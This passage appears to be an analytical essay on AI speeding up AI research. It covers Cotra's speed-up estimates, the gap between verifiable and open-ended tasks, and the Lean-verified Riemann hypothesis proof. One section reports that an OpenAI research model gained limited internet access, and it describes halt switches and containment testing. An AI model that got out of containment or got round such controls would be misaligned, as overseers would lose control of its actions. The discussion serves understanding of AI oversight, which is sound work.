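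### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a far greater speed-up for researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. If they normally provide half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If they provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
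2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so after several months researchers need an even greater speed-up to keep the same pace. Cotra guesses about 10.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is better than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

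If each more capable model speeds up researchers further, the effect compounds. Cotra says the "naive extrapolation" then leads to superintelligence within a year.

The estimate of 10 fits poorly with Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from a few months earlier. By Cotra's first two steps, a speed-up of 2.5 would make algorithms improve only 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Part of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's models improved between spring and autumn and Kwa assumed that AI helped only with code. But Cotra's figure is also very sensitive to the acceleration due to AI that it starts from. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same two steps give a speed-up for researchers of about 2.6 to 3.2, before the adjustment for harder ideas.

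A more basic objection is that researchers may have to wait for computers. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a faster team can write code and prepare tests in hours, but still needs cluster time, electricity and clean data to find out whether its ideas work. Cotra's second step already partly allows for this, which is why researchers must become so much faster to produce any given effect. The remaining disagreement is about how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and the company data support opposite answers. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck counts against O'Shei's worry for the next year, but provides little evidence about later years.

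Compounding also needs high enough returns to research, and most estimates put those returns close to the threshold. The extrapolation is a reasonable warning about how soon things could change. As a forecast, it assumes that the help from AI will keep growing faster than the difficulty of the work, which a year of faster progress can't establish.

### Work that is hard to score

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that this automation leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects.

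METR's assessment can't refute this claim, since it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. The optimisation and judgement tests at Anthropic fit the claim fairly well. Models became many times better at making code faster, while the win rate of their choices about what to do next rose from 51% to 64%. The two scales aren't comparable, though, because a win rate can't exceed 100%.

Further evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the obscure flag responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. However, the figures are less trustworthy because a copy of Claude judged all these sessions, partly by whether the user had to correct the agent.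 Finding the cause of a crash also has a clear answer, even if the instructions are vague.

The importance of this gap for self-improvement depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that choosing directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies even to a share that small. If people still did 5% of the work at their old speed, research could go at most twenty times faster. That would still be a very large change, and it wouldn't cap what the models can eventually do.

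AI research is also easier to verify than most work, because researchers can test whether a new training method lowers the error on held-out data. So the gap could be wide in law or management but fairly narrow in the research that produces the next model. The worst case for a self-improving system would be a gap within AI research itself, where it can measure whether its successor scores higher but not whether the successor is trustworthy.

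### Keeping up with the machines' output

People at Anthropic already have trouble keeping track of what their models do. Human review of code has become a bottleneck, and staff have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful, though limited, addition to human review.

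"Managing frontier AI risk" (OpenAI, November 2026) deals more with control than with speed. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

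These are the methods open to any small regulator of a large system (buffering, an off switch and checks by other machines), so nobody has to understand a model in detail to use them. But in 35 seconds, a thousand copies of a model writing 50 words a second each could produce 1.75 million words before they all stopped, and the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. The September incident also shows that containment can fail at a company trying to maintain it.

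### A proof too long to read

Mathematics offers the clearest case of people managing work they can't read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

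Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in the language Lean, was 17 million lines long. One person reading a line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need almost 23 years to finish it. But the Lean community certified it the next day, according to "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

This was possible because Lean checks every step against a small set of logical rules, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works. People still need to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem means what they think it means. They can do the latter by reading a short statement and the definitions behind it, without reading the proof.

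Lean also helps whoever is writing the proof. Once Lean has accepted an intermediate result, later steps can use it without rechecking its proof. The result is like one of Hora's finished units, which stays together when the watchmaker puts it down. A model can therefore build a proof far larger than it could consider all at once, and errors don't accumulate as they do in a long chain of unchecked steps.

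Five days after the first release, a version with 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions. The second is about 220 times shorter, and a person reading at the same speed could finish it in a little over five weeks. So most of the original length wasn't needed to prove the theorem. An AI system's first solution can be far more complicated than necessary, and a person who gives up on reading it may have been stopped by a poor draft rather than by a permanent limit on what people can understand.

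Shortening a proof is safe because Lean can check the new version from scratch. If someone removes a necessary step, the check fails. Ordinary software rarely has this protection. A shorter program may pass the same tests and still behave differently in a case that nobody tested, as happened to many of the coding agents' programs when new requirements arrived.

A short proof may still be hard to understand. Someone can check each of 76,000 lines without seeing the main idea, which a mathematician needs in order to use the method on another problem. But nobody has to read either version to know that the theorem is true.

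Proofs could also work for parts of an AI laboratory's software. A rule that a training program must never open a network connection is precise enough to prove, if the hardware behaves as expected. But nobody can yet state a trained model's goals that precisely. Making the model smaller doesn't help much. Developers can train a small network to imitate a large one, but people can't read the small one either, and it may act differently in situations that neither network was trained on.
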